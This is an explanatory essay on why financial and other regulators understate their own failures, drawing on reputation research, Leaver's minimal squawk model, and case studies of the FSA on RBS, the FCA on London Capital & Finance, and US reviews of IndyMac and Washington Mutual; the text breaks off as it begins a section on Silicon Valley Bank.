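# Why oversight bodies understate their own failures, and how AI oversight could resist it

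## What an overseer gains by understating a miss

Here, "overseer" means any body that checks others on the public's behalf. Bank supervisors examine lenders' books, aviation authorities certify aircraft, medicines agencies decide which drugs may be sold, and auditors vouch for company accounts. Overseers also include the handful of organisations, some public and some private, that have started in the past few years to test artificial intelligence systems for dangerous abilities.

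A miss is a danger or breach that an overseer failed to detect, or detected and failed to act on. It is certainly a miss when inspectors write up a cracked part and then let the aircraft fly, and it may be one when a bank fails a few months after its examiners rated it sound. Much of the evidence needed to explain a miss, such as inspection notes, internal emails and the worries of junior staff, is in the overseer's own files. The overseer therefore knows the most about the miss, but it often has a good deal to lose from a full account, because the public tends to judge overseers by what they catch. An understatement is an account of a miss that makes it look smaller, rarer, later or less the overseer's doing than the evidence shows.

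Understating a miss seldom takes an outright lie. Imagine a bridge inspectorate that passed a road bridge in March, seven months before the bridge fell down. It has several ways to shrink its own part in the story:

- Silence: the inspectorate comments on the rescue work and never mentions the March visit.
- Narrow scope: it orders an inquiry into the quality of the steel and leaves inspections out of the terms of reference.
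- Delay: it promises a full report and publishes one four years later, when the chief inspector has retired.
- A definition that excludes the event: it counts a "failed inspection" only where an inspector skipped a required step, so its total for the year is zero.
- Blame placed wholly on the overseen: it accuses the builder of hiding cracks and leaves out that its own inspector had photographed them.
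- Redaction: it releases the inquiry's findings with the pages on the March visit blacked out.

All of these have honest uses. Inquiries need limits, careful ones take time, and a redaction may protect a witness. Only a comparison with the underlying evidence can confirm a suspicion of understatement, and outsiders often cannot make that comparison. The known cases therefore leave out any understatement that succeeded.

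### Reputation before several audiences

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who studies why agencies guard their reputations, advises anyone puzzled by a regulator's behaviour to "look at the audience, and look at the threats" (quoted in Maor, *Taking Stock*). Carpenter and Krause (2012), in *Reputation and Public Administration*, define an organisation's reputation as a set of beliefs about its abilities, intentions, history and mission, held across a network of audiences. A bank supervisor's audiences include the legislature, the banks, depositors and the press, and they care about different things. *Taking Stock*, a review of this research, says an audience can ask whether an agency does its job, protects the people it serves, has the necessary skills and follows the rules. A missed bank failure immediately damages the supervisor's reputation for doing its job, and damages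 its reputation in the other three areas as details emerge.

In *Reputation‐Sourced Authority and the Prospect of Unchecked Bureaucratic Power*, Bertelli and Busuioc (2020) argue that a strong reputation discourages politicians from monitoring an agency's existing work and from attaching procedural limits to new tasks, because audiences that admire the agency will resist. They add that audiences can credit an agency with expertise it lacks. Their essay is theoretical and contains no measurements, but it identifies a reason to understate a miss: an overseer that protects its reputation stands to keep its powers and avoid new monitoring.

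Maor describes work on Israel's banking regulator, which tended to keep quiet about areas where its reputation was strong and to answer critics on core tasks where its reputation was weaker or still forming. *Organizational reputation, the content of public allegations, and regulatory communication* (Gilad, Maor and Ben-Nun Bloom, 2015) analysed the same regulator's responses to public criticism between 1996 and 2012. The regulator tended to deny that it was too strict, but was more willing to acknowledge a problem when critics called it too lenient, though it mostly blamed others. *Regulatory agencies, reputational threats, and communicative responses* (Bach, Jugl and colleagues, 2021) found a comparable pattern at BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, which prioritised criticism related to its central mission where its reputation was already weak.

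These studies show that agencies choose when to talk and whom to blame based on the threat to their reputation. The studies do not compare the regulators' answers with the files, so they cannot show how often an answer was an understatement.

### The minimal squawk model

In *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (2007), the Oxford economist Clare Leaver built a formal model of the fear of criticism. The phrase "minimal squawk" comes from George Hilton, who argued in 1972 that regulators pacify companies in the hope of a job with them later. Leaver's regulator wants to do good work and be thought capable, and has no hope of such a job. The paper cites a British health service manager with similar motives, who had no intention of "making a mistake that someone can criticize me on".

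The setting is electricity pricing. A company's unavoidable costs are either low or high, with equal probability, and only the company knows which. The regulator can be tough and open a review to cut what the company may charge, or be generous and leave the company alone. She should be tough when costs are low and generous when they are high. An outside evaluator, who stands for future employers or professional peers, watches and judges the regulator's ability.

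She acts on a private signal about the company's costs. An able regulator's signal is right more often than a less able one's, though both beat a coin toss. Each regulator knows her own ability and nobody else does. Her payoff is

u + δμ

where u is the satisfaction of a good decision (worth W if she gets it right and nothing if she does not), μ is the probability that the evaluator assigns to her being able, and δ is the weight she gives to her reputation.

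The company moves first. It never loses from a generous decision, so it announces that it will go public if a tough decision proves mistaken and will keep quiet about generous ones. This strategy, the squawk, exposes wrongly tough decisions. Wrongly generous decisions, which are misses, stay hidden because only the company knows about them and it profits from them.

Invented numbers can illustrate the threat. Suppose able regulators' signals are right 90% of the time and less able regulators' signals 60%. A tough decision that follows the signal is then wrong 10% of the time for an able regulator and 40% for a less able one. Suppose also that the evaluator starts at even odds on a regulator's ability and believes that every regulator follows her signal. If a tough decision proves right, his estimate that she is able rises to 60%, and if it proves wrong, the estimate falls to 20%. A generous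 decision teaches him nothing, so his estimate stays at 50%. An able regulator who is tough can therefore expect an average estimate of 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.56, which is higher than the 0.50 she would get by being generous. A less able regulator who is tough can expect only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.44, so her reputation is better served by generosity even when her signal favors a tough decision.

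Her conscience gives her a reason to follow the signal, since ignoring it cuts her chance of a right decision from 60% to 40%. With these numbers, she starts to ignore it once δ exceeds about 3.3 times W. But she cannot be generous every time, because if less able regulators were never tough, any tough decision would mark its maker as able, and she would gain by making one. In Leaver's equilibrium, able regulators follow their signals. Less able ones sometimes play safe instead, and do so more often as reputation matters more.

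The resulting bias is modest in this example. Solving Leaver's equilibrium condition for accuracies of 90% and 60% shows that even a less able regulator who cared about almost nothing except her reputation would still act on roughly 87% of her low-cost signals. The direction of the bias depends entirely on who exposes what. If the company exposed only wrongly generous decisions, less able regulators would lean towards toughness. The bias would disappear if every decision were exposed, or if none were.

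### Capture or reputation?

The older explanation for soft regulation is regulatory capture, in which an overseer serves the interests of those it oversees. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define the term demandingly. Their definition, which the New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* quotes in full, requires that regulation turn away from the public interest and towards the industry's, consistently or repeatedly, and that the industry cause this "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Carpenter and Moss think that observers diagnose capture far too readily. People who diagnose it often cite an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney told a railroad president that the new Interstate Commerce Commission could be made useful to the railroads. As Carpenter and Moss observe, the letter contains a prediction by one man with a stake in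 the matter and proves nothing about what the commission later did.

Leaver found a setting in which the two explanations make opposite predictions. US states regulate electricity prices through public utility commissions, whose members serve fixed terms of different lengths. A commissioner on a short term will soon need another job, so she should care more about her reputation and open fewer reviews when companies' costs are falling and a review is probably justified. If capture is the explanation, reviews should instead become rarer as terms lengthen, because a company has more time to build trust with a commissioner and trade favours.

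The data covered 99 electric utilities in 39 states from 1982 to 1990. Five states changed their commissioners' terms in those years. Their average term fell from 6.6 to 4.8 years, and the share of their utilities facing a new review fell from 64% to 5%. In 24 states that kept long terms, the share fell from 57% to 25%. The drop was 26 percentage points larger in the states that changed terms, which fits the squawk model, although with so few states the difference is significant only at the 10% level.

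Leaver then ran regressions that controlled for earlier reviews and for the circumstances of the company, the commission and the state. Moving from a five-year to a six-year term raised the probability of a review in a given year by 12 percentage points where operating costs had fallen most sharply, and made no difference where they had risen fastest. The average effect was about 6 points. Each extra year of term was also associated with household prices that were about 0.067 cents per kilowatt-hour lower. Leaver estimated this difference at about $20 per household a year, but that figure implies annual consumption of nearly 31,000 kilowatt-hours, around three times what an American home normally uses, so $7 is more likely.

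Leaver rejected the capture hypothesis on this evidence, and did so again in the *American Economic Review* version, Leaver (2009). Leaver accepted that the positive evidence for minimal squawk is weaker. The yearbooks behind the data did not consistently record whether the company or the commission had asked for a review, so the figures mix the two, although the lower prices under longer terms suggest that commissions drove the difference. Commissioners on long terms may also open more reviews because they have learned how. But when states shortened terms, the number of reviews dropped at once, before anyone could have lost experience. The data also cannot rule out mixed motives, where companies could have used favours but found threats cheaper.

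The Cicero Institute, a US policy think tank, takes that last point further in *Squawking & Capture*. It argues that Leaver tested only a narrow form of capture, close to bribery, and that in practice the largest companies have the most favours to offer and can also complain the loudest. On that view, squawk is one of the ways capture works. This criticism of the test seems right, but the distinction between squawk and capture still matters for anyone designing an overseer, because short terms are a standard remedy for capture and, on Leaver's evidence, may make regulators more timid. The two motives should also lead overseers to explain a miss differently. A captured overseer has reason to protect the company's reputation as well as its own, whereas one that fears only for its own reputation benefits from blaming the company.

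### From decisions to disclosure

Leaver's model covers decisions such as whether to open a review, but not the regulator's choice of whether to admit a mistake. A simple inequality can extend the model to disclosure. The inequality is an illustration, not a published result.

Suppose an overseer has found a miss in its own files. Admitting it costs M, in lost standing, lost powers or lost jobs. If the overseer hides the miss and someone finds out, it pays M plus a further penalty K for the concealment. Call the probability of discovery p. Hiding then costs p(M + K) on average, so hiding pays when

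p < M / (M + K)

With M = 10 and K = 15, the threshold is 10/25, or 0.4. An overseer that puts the chance of discovery at 30% expects to lose 7.5 by hiding the miss and 10 by admitting it, so it has a reason to hide. At 50%, the expected loss from hiding rises to 12.5, so it does better to admit the miss.

Designers of oversight can therefore raise p, raise K or lower M. Giving an outside body access to the files, for instance, would raise p. Raising K to 40 lowers the threshold to 0.2. Lowering M means that an admitted miss does the overseer less harm, and halving it to 5 lowers the threshold to 0.25. Leaver's proposals bear on p and M. Subsidised forums for consumers would help expose mistakes that favour companies, and independent public audits could publicise good decisions as well as bad ones, which would reduce the harm from any single error.

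Economists have long studied the same choice for people who break rules. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, showed that self-reporting saves enforcement effort, because nobody has to detect the offenders who come forward, and spares those offenders the uncertainty of waiting to see whether they are caught. The state can set the fines for offenders, but it has much less control over M for an overseer, because newspapers, legislators and professional peers largely determine it.

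The inequality also leaves out who bears M and K. M falls on the people in charge today, while K may fall on their successors, which makes delay attractive even when p is high. K also depends on the form of the understatement. It is larger for a false denial, which is a lie, than for an inquiry drawn too narrowly, which the agency can defend as an honest judgement about scope. Disasters attract journalists, courts and parliamentary committees, so p is high for them. It is probably much lower for a miss that did no harm only by luck, so the temptation to say nothing should be strongest in those cases.

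Fear for its reputation can also make an overseer stricter or more open. In Leaver's model, regulators are too strict when the critics with the information are the ones who suffer from leniency. A damaged reputation can also move an agency to act. *How Does the SEC Respond to Reputation Shocks?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) reports that a staff scandal at the US Securities and Exchange Commission measurably affected its investigations and enforcement. On openness, Bach and colleagues describe a comparison of regulators accused of underestimating the health risks of the weedkiller glyphosate. The one with a strong reputation stayed almost silent, while those still building theirs justified themselves in public. An overseer whose record is better than its critics assume has good reason to publish all of it, just as Leaver's able regulator welcomes having a tough decision checked.

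Overseers can sometimes defend their silence as being in the public interest. If a bank supervisor admits that it misjudged one bank, depositors may doubt every other bank it has passed, including sound ones, and a run can ruin a sound bank. This argument is serious during a panic, but it loses most of its force afterwards, when an account of the miss can no longer set off the run the supervisor feared.

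## The UK regulator's account of the Royal Bank of Scotland failure

The Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) collapsed in October 2008, when other lenders would no longer fund it. The British government then put in £45.5 billion and became its main owner. The bank's supervisor, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), spent more than a year and a half investigating whether anyone at RBS had broken the rules, and closed the investigation on 2 December 2010 with a 298-word statement. By then the panic of 2008 was long over, and a frank account of how RBS failed could hardly have set off a run on it.

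Mondo Visione's *UK's Financial Services Authority Closes Supervisory Investigation Of Royal Bank of Scotland* (2010) contains the full text of the FSA's statement. The statement does not mention the FSA's own supervision of RBS before the collapse. The FSA blamed a series of bad decisions by RBS, chiefly its 2007 purchase of the Dutch bank ABN AMRO and the aggressive expansion of its investment bank. It reported no fraud, no lack of integrity and no failure of governance by the bank's board, and it ruled out enforcement action.

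The FSA gave a legal reason for not publishing more. The London law firm RPC explained in *FSA report into RBS* (2011) that section 348 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 bars the regulator from disclosing confidential information without the consent of both whoever supplied it and whoever it concerns. RPC added that the bar also prevents disclosure under freedom of information requests. It was also the FSA's standing practice to announce enforcement cases only when they ended in a penalty.

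Both reasons cover the evidence about RBS, but they do much less to explain the silence about the FSA, because the size of its supervision team, its board's agendas and its letters to ministers were its own affairs. The scope of the investigation explains that silence better. The FSA's lawyers had looked at the ABN AMRO purchase, documents RBS had issued to investors, and the conduct of Johnny Cameron, who chaired the investment bank, but nobody had asked them to judge the supervisors.

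Adair Turner, the FSA's chairman, defended the decision in the *Financial Times*, writing that a report "would reveal the same deficiencies of regulatory philosophy already identified" (quoted in World Socialist Web Site, 2010). A general admission about philosophy leaves out what the supervisors of one particular bank knew and did. But his argument had some merit, because the FSA had already published a critical internal audit of its work on Northern Rock, a mortgage lender that failed in 2007, and Turner's own review of the crisis had found the whole approach to supervision inadequate. He had also become chairman only in September 2008, so he had few decisions of his own to hide.

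### How Parliament obtained the long report

Andrew Tyrie chaired the Treasury Committee, the group of MPs that scrutinises financial regulators. According to UK Parliament's *Treasury Committee Chairman Questions RBS Secrecy* (2010), he asked Turner for a summary of the investigation that the FSA could release with the consent of those involved. Turner agreed the next day and went beyond the request by offering an account of why RBS failed, including any key deficiencies in the FSA's own supervision.

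City A.M. reported in *FSA to reveal full RBS view* that the FSA had previously maintained that RBS was blocking release and that no publishable document existed. RBS responded that it had "no objection". But Professional Adviser's *RBS blocks FSA report of its near-collapse* later relayed a BBC report that the bank had refused consent, which Turner called "extremely unsatisfactory". RPC mentioned that the bank's lawyers were concerned about legal action in the United States. The FSA had hoped to publish by the end of March 2011 but did not do so until December.

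The FSA wrote the report itself. Its head of internal audit, Rosemary Hilary, led the team that covered the causes of the failure and the quality of supervision, and reported directly to Turner. In May 2011 the committee and the FSA agreed on two outside reviewers to check the work, the former banker Sir David Walker and the lawyer Bill Knight. They were to examine whether the report fairly reflected the FSA's findings, as well as the FSA's analysis of its own supervision, according to UK Parliament's *Independent review of Financial Services Authority Report on RBS* (2011). Business Recorder's *Independent experts take control of RBS* (2011) reports that they had full access to the team and its material, and that the committee allowed them to take evidence from people the FSA had not consulted.

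The check made a difference, though outsiders cannot tell how much the text changed without seeing the drafts. Mortgage Solutions' *TSC advisers pressured FSA to scrutinise role in RBS failure* (2011) lists five places where Walker and Knight thought the draft needed material changes. These included how far the FSA's board had set or endorsed the relevant policies before the collapse, how its staff had responded to the ABN AMRO deal, and why the FSA had investigated some matters and not others. The team that wrote the draft was independent of the FSA's executives and worked for a chairman who had publicly promised candour, yet the draft was thinnest on some of the points most awkward for the FSA.

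People criticised in the draft also had a right to comment. The Independent's *Criticism of Sir Fred Goodwin removed from FSA report* says that lawyers for Goodwin, the RBS chief executive, complained about a remark that he had too little experience to run an international bank, and the FSA cut it. Knight told MPs that the cut was fair, because the FSA had offered no evidence for what amounted to a charge of incompetence.

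### What the FSA admitted in 450 pages

The Financial Services Authority's finished report, *The failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland* (2011), is about 450 pages long. It attributes ultimate responsibility for the failure to the bank's management and board, but it also describes in detail the supervision of the bank, which the short statement had left out.

RBS operated in more than 50 countries and employed 226,400 people at the end of 2007. Seven FSA staff supervised it in January 2005. In February 2007 the FSA merged that team with the one for Barclays, and by October, when the ABN AMRO purchase went through, RBS's half of the merged team had four and a half people. One person covered the investment banks of both RBS and Barclays. After that person left in September 2007, a colleague did the work on top of an existing job until the FSA found a replacement at the end of April 2008. By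 June 2011 the RBS team had 23 members.

Between January 2006 and July 2007, the FSA's board discussed 61 major topics, only one of which concerned the financial soundness of banks. The FSA focused much more on whether firms treated their customers fairly. It had also given low priority to liquidity, meaning a bank's ability to find cash when it needs it, and RBS finally failed because it ran short of cash. Firms that cooperated and seemed well run earned a "regulatory dividend" of lighter supervision. RBS earned one in both 2006 and 2007, and the number of problems the FSA wanted it to address fell from 42 in 2005 to 16 in 2007.

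RBS led the consortium that bought ABN AMRO, and it bid after receiving little more from that bank than "two lever arch folders and a CD". The FSA learned of the planned bid in April 2007. It had no duty to approve the deal and no set procedure for large takeovers, and it did not test in detail how the purchase would affect RBS's capital and cash. Its formal risk letter to the RBS board that October specifically excluded the risks of the bid. Supervisors planned to assess those risks in the second half of 2008, but RBS failed before they did so.

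**Political pressure.** Gordon Brown, then chancellor, promised in 2005 "not just a light touch but a limited touch". When the prime minister, Tony Blair, complained that year of heavy-handed supervision, the FSA's chairman reassured him by pointing out that only six people supervised HSBC. The FSA board saw the letter and did not object. The review team thought it almost certain that proposals for tougher supervision before the summer of 2007 would have met extensive complaints about harm to London's competitiveness. That is plausible, though the FSA never made such proposals. This part of the report was convenient for ministers in the new government. On the day it was published, Hoban used it in *Statement by the Financial Secretary to the Treasury, Mark Hoban MP* to attack the Labour politicians who had designed the system.

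The supervisors' leniency also helped RBS's executives. The FSA could act against them only if their decisions had been outside the bounds of reasonableness at the time. Its lawyers judged this partly by what the FSA had known and how it had approached the matter. An overseer may therefore find it hard to punish a practice it has tolerated.

### Did the long report let the FSA off?

In *FSA exonerates RBS executives and itself*, the finance magazine Euromoney complained that the regulator gave itself the same excuse it had given the bankers, that they had made honest mistakes in line with the thinking of the day. The complaint has considerable merit. The review team asked whether supervisors had followed the FSA's "prevailing practices and approach" and found that they generally had. The one notable exception was that they never firmly established how much capital RBS held at the end of March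 2008. This was an easy test to pass, because the prevailing approach was itself the main failure.

The FSA also said that its senior management and board were responsible for the approach, but it did not connect particular mistakes to particular managers. The MP David Ruffley asked why at a hearing. According to Ruffley's transcript, Knight replied that officials had largely done their jobs and that "it was what was expected of them that was wrong".

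The report also makes a comparison that favours the FSA more than its own figures justify. To show that supervisors had watched RBS more closely than Northern Rock, the review team counted 511 meetings with RBS between 2005 and its failure, and called this higher than the average for large British banks, which was 472. But only 119 of these were regularly scheduled meetings with senior managers and heads of control functions, the kind meant for spotting new risks. The average for large British banks was 204.

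Some of the report's admissions, however, suggest that it was not a whitewash. In 2005 supervisors showed Goodwin a draft of their risk letter before it went to his board, and accepted two changes that the review team thought they should have refused. One change may have kept the board from learning that the FSA had not always found its dealings with the bank's executives constructive. Outsiders would have been unlikely to discover these changes on their own.

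MPs judged the FSA's handling of the ABN AMRO deal more harshly than the FSA's own review did. The review team thought it reasonable that the FSA's leaders did not step in during the autumn of 2007, though it accepted that the FSA arguably could and should have found some way to prevent the deal. The Treasury Committee called the failure to intervene a "serious misjudgement" and thought the FSA could have acted indirectly, for example by demanding more capital, as Out-Law reported in *New financial regulator needs explicit power to block large bank mergers*.

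The same committee report concluded that the 298-word statement reflected serious flaws in the FSA's culture and a misunderstanding of its duty to account for itself, according to UK Parliament's *FSA should have intervened in RBS takeover of ABN AMRO* (2012). By then Turner had acknowledged that he should have seen the need for a public explanation. Tyrie credited him for his commitment to the FSA's report, but said it would never have appeared without persistent pressure from the committee.

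### A duty to investigate

A regulator's candour should not depend on a committee chairman's persistence, and the committee pressed for a legal obligation while Parliament was rewriting the law. The Financial Services Act 2012 replaced the FSA with the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which became responsible for the soundness of banks, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which became responsible for the treatment of customers and the conduct of markets. Each must investigate its own possible failures, under different tests.

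Section 73 requires the FCA to investigate and report to the Treasury if two conditions hold. First, events at a regulated firm or investment fund indicated a significant failure to protect consumers, or did or could have done significant harm to the integrity of the financial system or to competition. Second, those events might not have happened, or might have done less damage, without a serious failure in the regulatory system or in the way the FCA ran it. The Treasury publishes the report.

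The weak point is that the duty applies where "it appears to the FCA" that both parts are met, so the regulator must suspect itself of a serious failure before it has to investigate. In the United States, an inspector general must review the supervision of any failed bank that costs the deposit insurance fund more than a set sum, whether or not the supervisor thinks it did anything wrong. But the British Act also requires the FCA to investigate where the Treasury considers it to be in the public interest.

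Some threshold for these reports is reasonable, because a regulator that wrote a long report on every failed firm would have little time for the surviving ones. Martin Wheatley, the FCA's first chief executive, argued in remarks carried by Out-Law that "a regulatory system that removed all risk would be prohibitively expensive". When the FCA set out its policy, it pointed out that the FSA had published three reports on its own effectiveness without any agreed definition of regulatory failure. The Act defined the term but left the regulator to make the first decision on whether its own conduct met the definition.

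### London Capital & Finance

London Capital & Finance (LCF) sold "mini-bonds", which are loans that ordinary savers make to a company and cannot easily sell on. It went into administration in January 2019, owing about £237 million to some 11,600 people. The FCA had authorised the firm, which made it look safe, although issuing the bonds was not itself a regulated activity.

In May 2019 the Treasury used the second route and directed the FCA to set up an investigation, so the FCA did not first have to find that it had probably failed. With the Treasury's approval, it appointed Dame Elizabeth Gloster, a retired Court of Appeal judge. Her report, which the Treasury published in December 2020, was far blunter than the FSA's on RBS. She concluded that the FCA had not supervised LCF effectively and that the bondholders had been entitled to more protection. Staff had concentrated on the firm's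 tiny regulated business and paid too little attention to the bonds. They had also mishandled warnings, including a 2015 letter from a financial adviser.

Gloster also named three senior people as responsible for particular failings, including Andrew Bailey, who ran the FCA from 2016 until he became governor of the Bank of England in March 2020. Those she criticised saw the relevant passages before publication, and Bailey asked her in his representations to remove the references to individual responsibility. She refused, and disclosed the request in the report.

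Bailey told the Treasury Committee in February 2021 that he had never asked her to remove his name. He said he accepted responsibility as chief executive, and he apologised to the bondholders. He objected that readers would take "responsible" to mean personally culpable, when he had inherited an organisation in need of an overhaul and had started one. A chief executive can indeed answer for a failure without having made the bad decision. But his edit would have attributed the failings to no one, much as the RBS report did, even though the FCA itself requires banks to make named senior managers responsible for each part of the business.

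The Treasury had used its power once before, in 2018, to order a review of how supervisors had handled the Co-operative Bank. In both cases the order came from the Treasury, not from a regulator's own conclusion about its conduct. The Gloster inquiry appears to be the only one into the FCA under the Act so far, and both routes to an inquiry are still in place.

The FCA has also commissioned reviews voluntarily, with mixed results. In one, the barrister John Swift examined a compensation scheme for businesses to which banks had mis-sold complex interest-rate products. He concluded in 2021 that the FSA had wrongly excluded about a third of the customers from the scheme. The FCA published his report but rejected that conclusion.

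## US bank supervisors and the reviews that follow a failure

Under the British Act, an inquiry starts only if the regulator suspects that it has failed or the Treasury orders one. American bank supervisors have less say over whether they are reviewed. One example is the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), a bureau of the US Treasury that supervised savings banks, or thrifts, which mainly made home loans. On 11 July 2008 the OTS closed IndyMac, a large Californian thrift that had specialised in mortgages for borrowers who gave little proof of their income.

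In its press release that day, the OTS said the immediate cause of the failure was a run by depositors, which it linked to a letter in which Senator Charles Schumer had questioned the bank's soundness. The letter did frighten depositors, who withdrew about $1.3 billion over the next eleven working days. But the bank's loans were already going bad when Schumer wrote it, and the OTS left out how it had supervised the bank.

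The Treasury's Office of Inspector General (OIG) published the fuller account seven months later, in *Material Loss Review of IndyMac Bank, FSB* (2009). According to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators ignored ills at IndyMac*, the inspector general put the cost to the deposit insurance fund at $10.7 billion and thought the OTS should have taken enforcement action more than two years before the bank closed. The OTS had noted trouble with IndyMac's cash flow in 2005. In 2006 an examiner at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which runs the insurance fund, warned the OTS about one of the bank's sources of borrowing.

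Treasury OIG told Congress that the OTS had examined IndyMac regularly and on time and had identified its problems, but had been slow to make the bank correct them. The inspector general reached the same conclusion about the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency's supervision of three other failed banks.

### Capital that arrived after the quarter ended

The inspector general's staff also found something they had not been looking for. US rules grade banks by their capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses. A "well capitalized" bank needs, among other things, total capital of at least 10% of its risk-weighted assets. A bank that falls to "adequately capitalized" needs the FDIC's permission to take brokered deposits, which IndyMac relied on. These are large sums that brokers place with whichever bank pays the most.

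In early May 2008, while IndyMac was preparing its report for the quarter that ended on 31 March, its auditors wanted adjustments that would have taken its capital below the 10% it needed to count as well capitalised. Its parent company put in $18 million on 9 May. Darrel Dochow, who ran the western region of the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), let the bank count the money as if it had arrived by the end of March. IndyMac could then report that it was well capitalised, which spared it from having to take certain steps with the FDIC, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by Calculated Risk (2008) in *OTS Official Accused of Backdating IndyMac Capital Infusion*. Henn (2008), in *IndyMac backdating helped downfall*, explained that the normal rules would otherwise have cut off its brokered deposits.

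The $18 million was less than 0.2% of what the failure eventually cost, too little to save the bank. It mattered because it preserved IndyMac's "well capitalized" label. A downgrade in May would have shown the FDIC and large depositors that the bank was in trouble and raised the question of why its supervisor had not acted sooner.

The inspector general then looked for other cases and found six in all, which Treasury OIG's *OTS Involvement With Backdated Capital Contributions by Thrifts* (2009) describes. A passage that beSpacific quotes covers the OTS's conduct in most of them. At one thrift, the agency's senior deputy director was himself responsible for the backdating. Another thrift backdated a contribution after the OTS had told it not to, and the OTS let the figures stand. It also let them stand at two thrifts where it discovered the backdating afterwards, in one case too late for the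 thrift to amend its reports. It ordered a thrift to reverse the entry only once. American Banker's *Watchdog Report Sharply Criticizes OTS for Backdating* reported that the inspector general found it "alarming" that such senior officials had directed or authorised backdating at two thrifts.

The OTS removed Dochow from his duties. In letters that journalists obtained through a freedom of information request, its director, John Reich, conceded that IndyMac should not have included the $18 million in its March figures. But the agency played down the practice. Its spokesman said that each transaction would have been acceptable if the thrift had recorded a promissory note from its parent, so the cases came down to "a piece of paper in a file", according to International Business Times' *U.S. bank regulators directed capital backdating*. According to American Banker's *Treasury IG Faults OTS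 for Allowing Backdating*, the acting director added that nobody had misled investors, because moving money from a parent to its thrift left the group's published equity unchanged.

The point about investors is partly fair, since they owned shares in the parent, but the FDIC and the depositors depended on the thrift itself. The lack of a note also mattered, because a note would have bound the parent to pay. Without one, IndyMac had neither the money nor a claim to it on 31 March.

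The Office of Thrift Supervision's next annual report, *OTS Annual Report 2009*, opens by describing a crisis that began in the housing market and had an "inordinate impact" on thrifts, 17 of which failed between 2008 and the end of the fiscal year. The housing crash would have hurt any supervisor of mortgage lenders, but it does not explain two years of slow enforcement at IndyMac.

### Washington Mutual

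Washington Mutual (WaMu) had about $307 billion in assets, nearly ten times as much as IndyMac. Its collapse on 25 September 2008 was the largest bank failure in US history. The inspectors general of the Treasury and the FDIC published a joint evaluation of WaMu's supervision in April 2010.

US supervisors give each bank an overall rating from 1, the best, to 5. The Office of Thrift Supervision rated Washington Mutual 2, meaning fundamentally sound, at every full examination from 2001 to 2007, although its examiners criticised the bank's lending standards and risk controls throughout those years. The examiners relied largely on the bank to track whether it had fixed the problems, and the agency took no enforcement action over its lending until 2008, when the losses had begun. The agency lowered the rating to 3 in February 2008 and to 4 on 18 September, a week before the bank failed.

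WaMu was also the OTS's biggest source of income. Like other US bank supervisors of the time, the OTS relied on fees from the institutions it supervised, and WaMu paid between 12% and 15% of the total from 2003 to 2008. A thrift that disliked its supervisor could apply for a different kind of charter and pay its fees to another agency. A Senate investigation found an email in which Reich called WaMu's chief executive "my largest constituent". The fees gave the OTS a reason to keep WaMu content, but this doesn't prove that they led to the good ratings. Like any supervisor, the OTS was also reluctant to declare a bank unsound after calling it sound for years.

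Unlike the OTS, the FDIC did not depend on WaMu's fees, and it would have to pay depositors if the bank failed. Its staff thought WaMu riskier than the OTS did and asked to take part in examinations. The OTS resisted, and at one stage refused to let FDIC examiners review the bank's loan files. It relied on a 2002 agreement between the agencies that required the FDIC to show first that a bank posed a heightened risk, but the FDIC needed information from inside the bank to show that. ProPublica's *IndyMac Exposes Rift Between Regulators* described similar friction over IndyMac. In the summer of 2008 the FDIC pressed for a rating of 4 at WaMu, while the OTS held out for the better rating of 3. The agencies loosened the 2002 agreement in July 2010, three months after the inspectors general had criticised it.

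The OTS argued in its defence that WaMu met its capital requirements to the end and failed because it ran out of cash. Depositors had withdrawn $16.7 billion in ten days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. This was accurate, and few banks could have easily withstood such a run. But depositors withdrew their money from WaMu because they doubted its mortgages, and its examiners had recorded the same doubts for years.

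### How a material loss review works

The IndyMac report was a material loss review, a type of review Congress created in 1991 after an earlier wave of thrift failures. Section 38(k) of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act requires one whenever a bank failure causes a "material" loss to the insurance fund. In 2008 that meant a loss of more than $25 million or 2% of the bank's assets, whichever was greater. After the failures that followed, inspectors general had so many reviews to write that Congress raised the threshold in 2010. It has been $50 million since 2014.

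When it becomes apparent that a bank failure has caused a material loss, the inspector general of the agency that supervised the bank has six months by law to report on it. The report must explain why the bank's problems caused the loss, review how the agency supervised the bank, and recommend how to prevent such losses in future. For smaller losses, the inspector general reports every six months on why the banks failed and whether anything unusual justifies a full review.

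A supervisor has few ways to stop an inquiry. The size of the loss triggers it, and the supervisor cannot make the loss smaller by describing it differently. The inspector general has a legal right to the agency's records. Anyone can request the finished report under freedom of information law, and the agency may not black out its internal deliberations or bank examination findings, which it could normally withhold. Banking secrecy, the reason the FSA gave for its silence on RBS, is therefore much less of an obstacle. The IndyMac review appeared less than eight months after the bank closed, whereas the FSA took more than three years over RBS.

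The inspector general can make mistakes too. Six days after publishing the IndyMac review, the office reposted it with a notice on the front saying that a loan it had listed as $517 million was actually $517,000. Openly correcting such a large error is the kind of candour that reviewers ask of supervisors.

The main weakness is that the requirement for a review depends on the insurance fund's loss. JPMorgan Chase bought WaMu's banking business for $1.9 billion on the day it failed, so the largest bank failure in the country's history cost the fund nothing and the law required no review. The FDIC had estimated that the loss could have reached $41.5 billion. The two inspectors general wrote their evaluation voluntarily. If they had been less willing or busier, a lucky sale could have kept any inspector general from examining the OTS's ratings of WaMu.

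The OTS played down its failures, but Congress still abolished it in the same 2010 law that raised the threshold. Other agencies took over its work the following year.

### Four reviews of Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology start-ups and their investors, and 94% of its deposits were above the insurance limit. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. According to Times of Oman's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure* (2026), the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on selling securities on 8 March 2023, customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank on 10 March, when it expected customers to withdraw another $100 billion.

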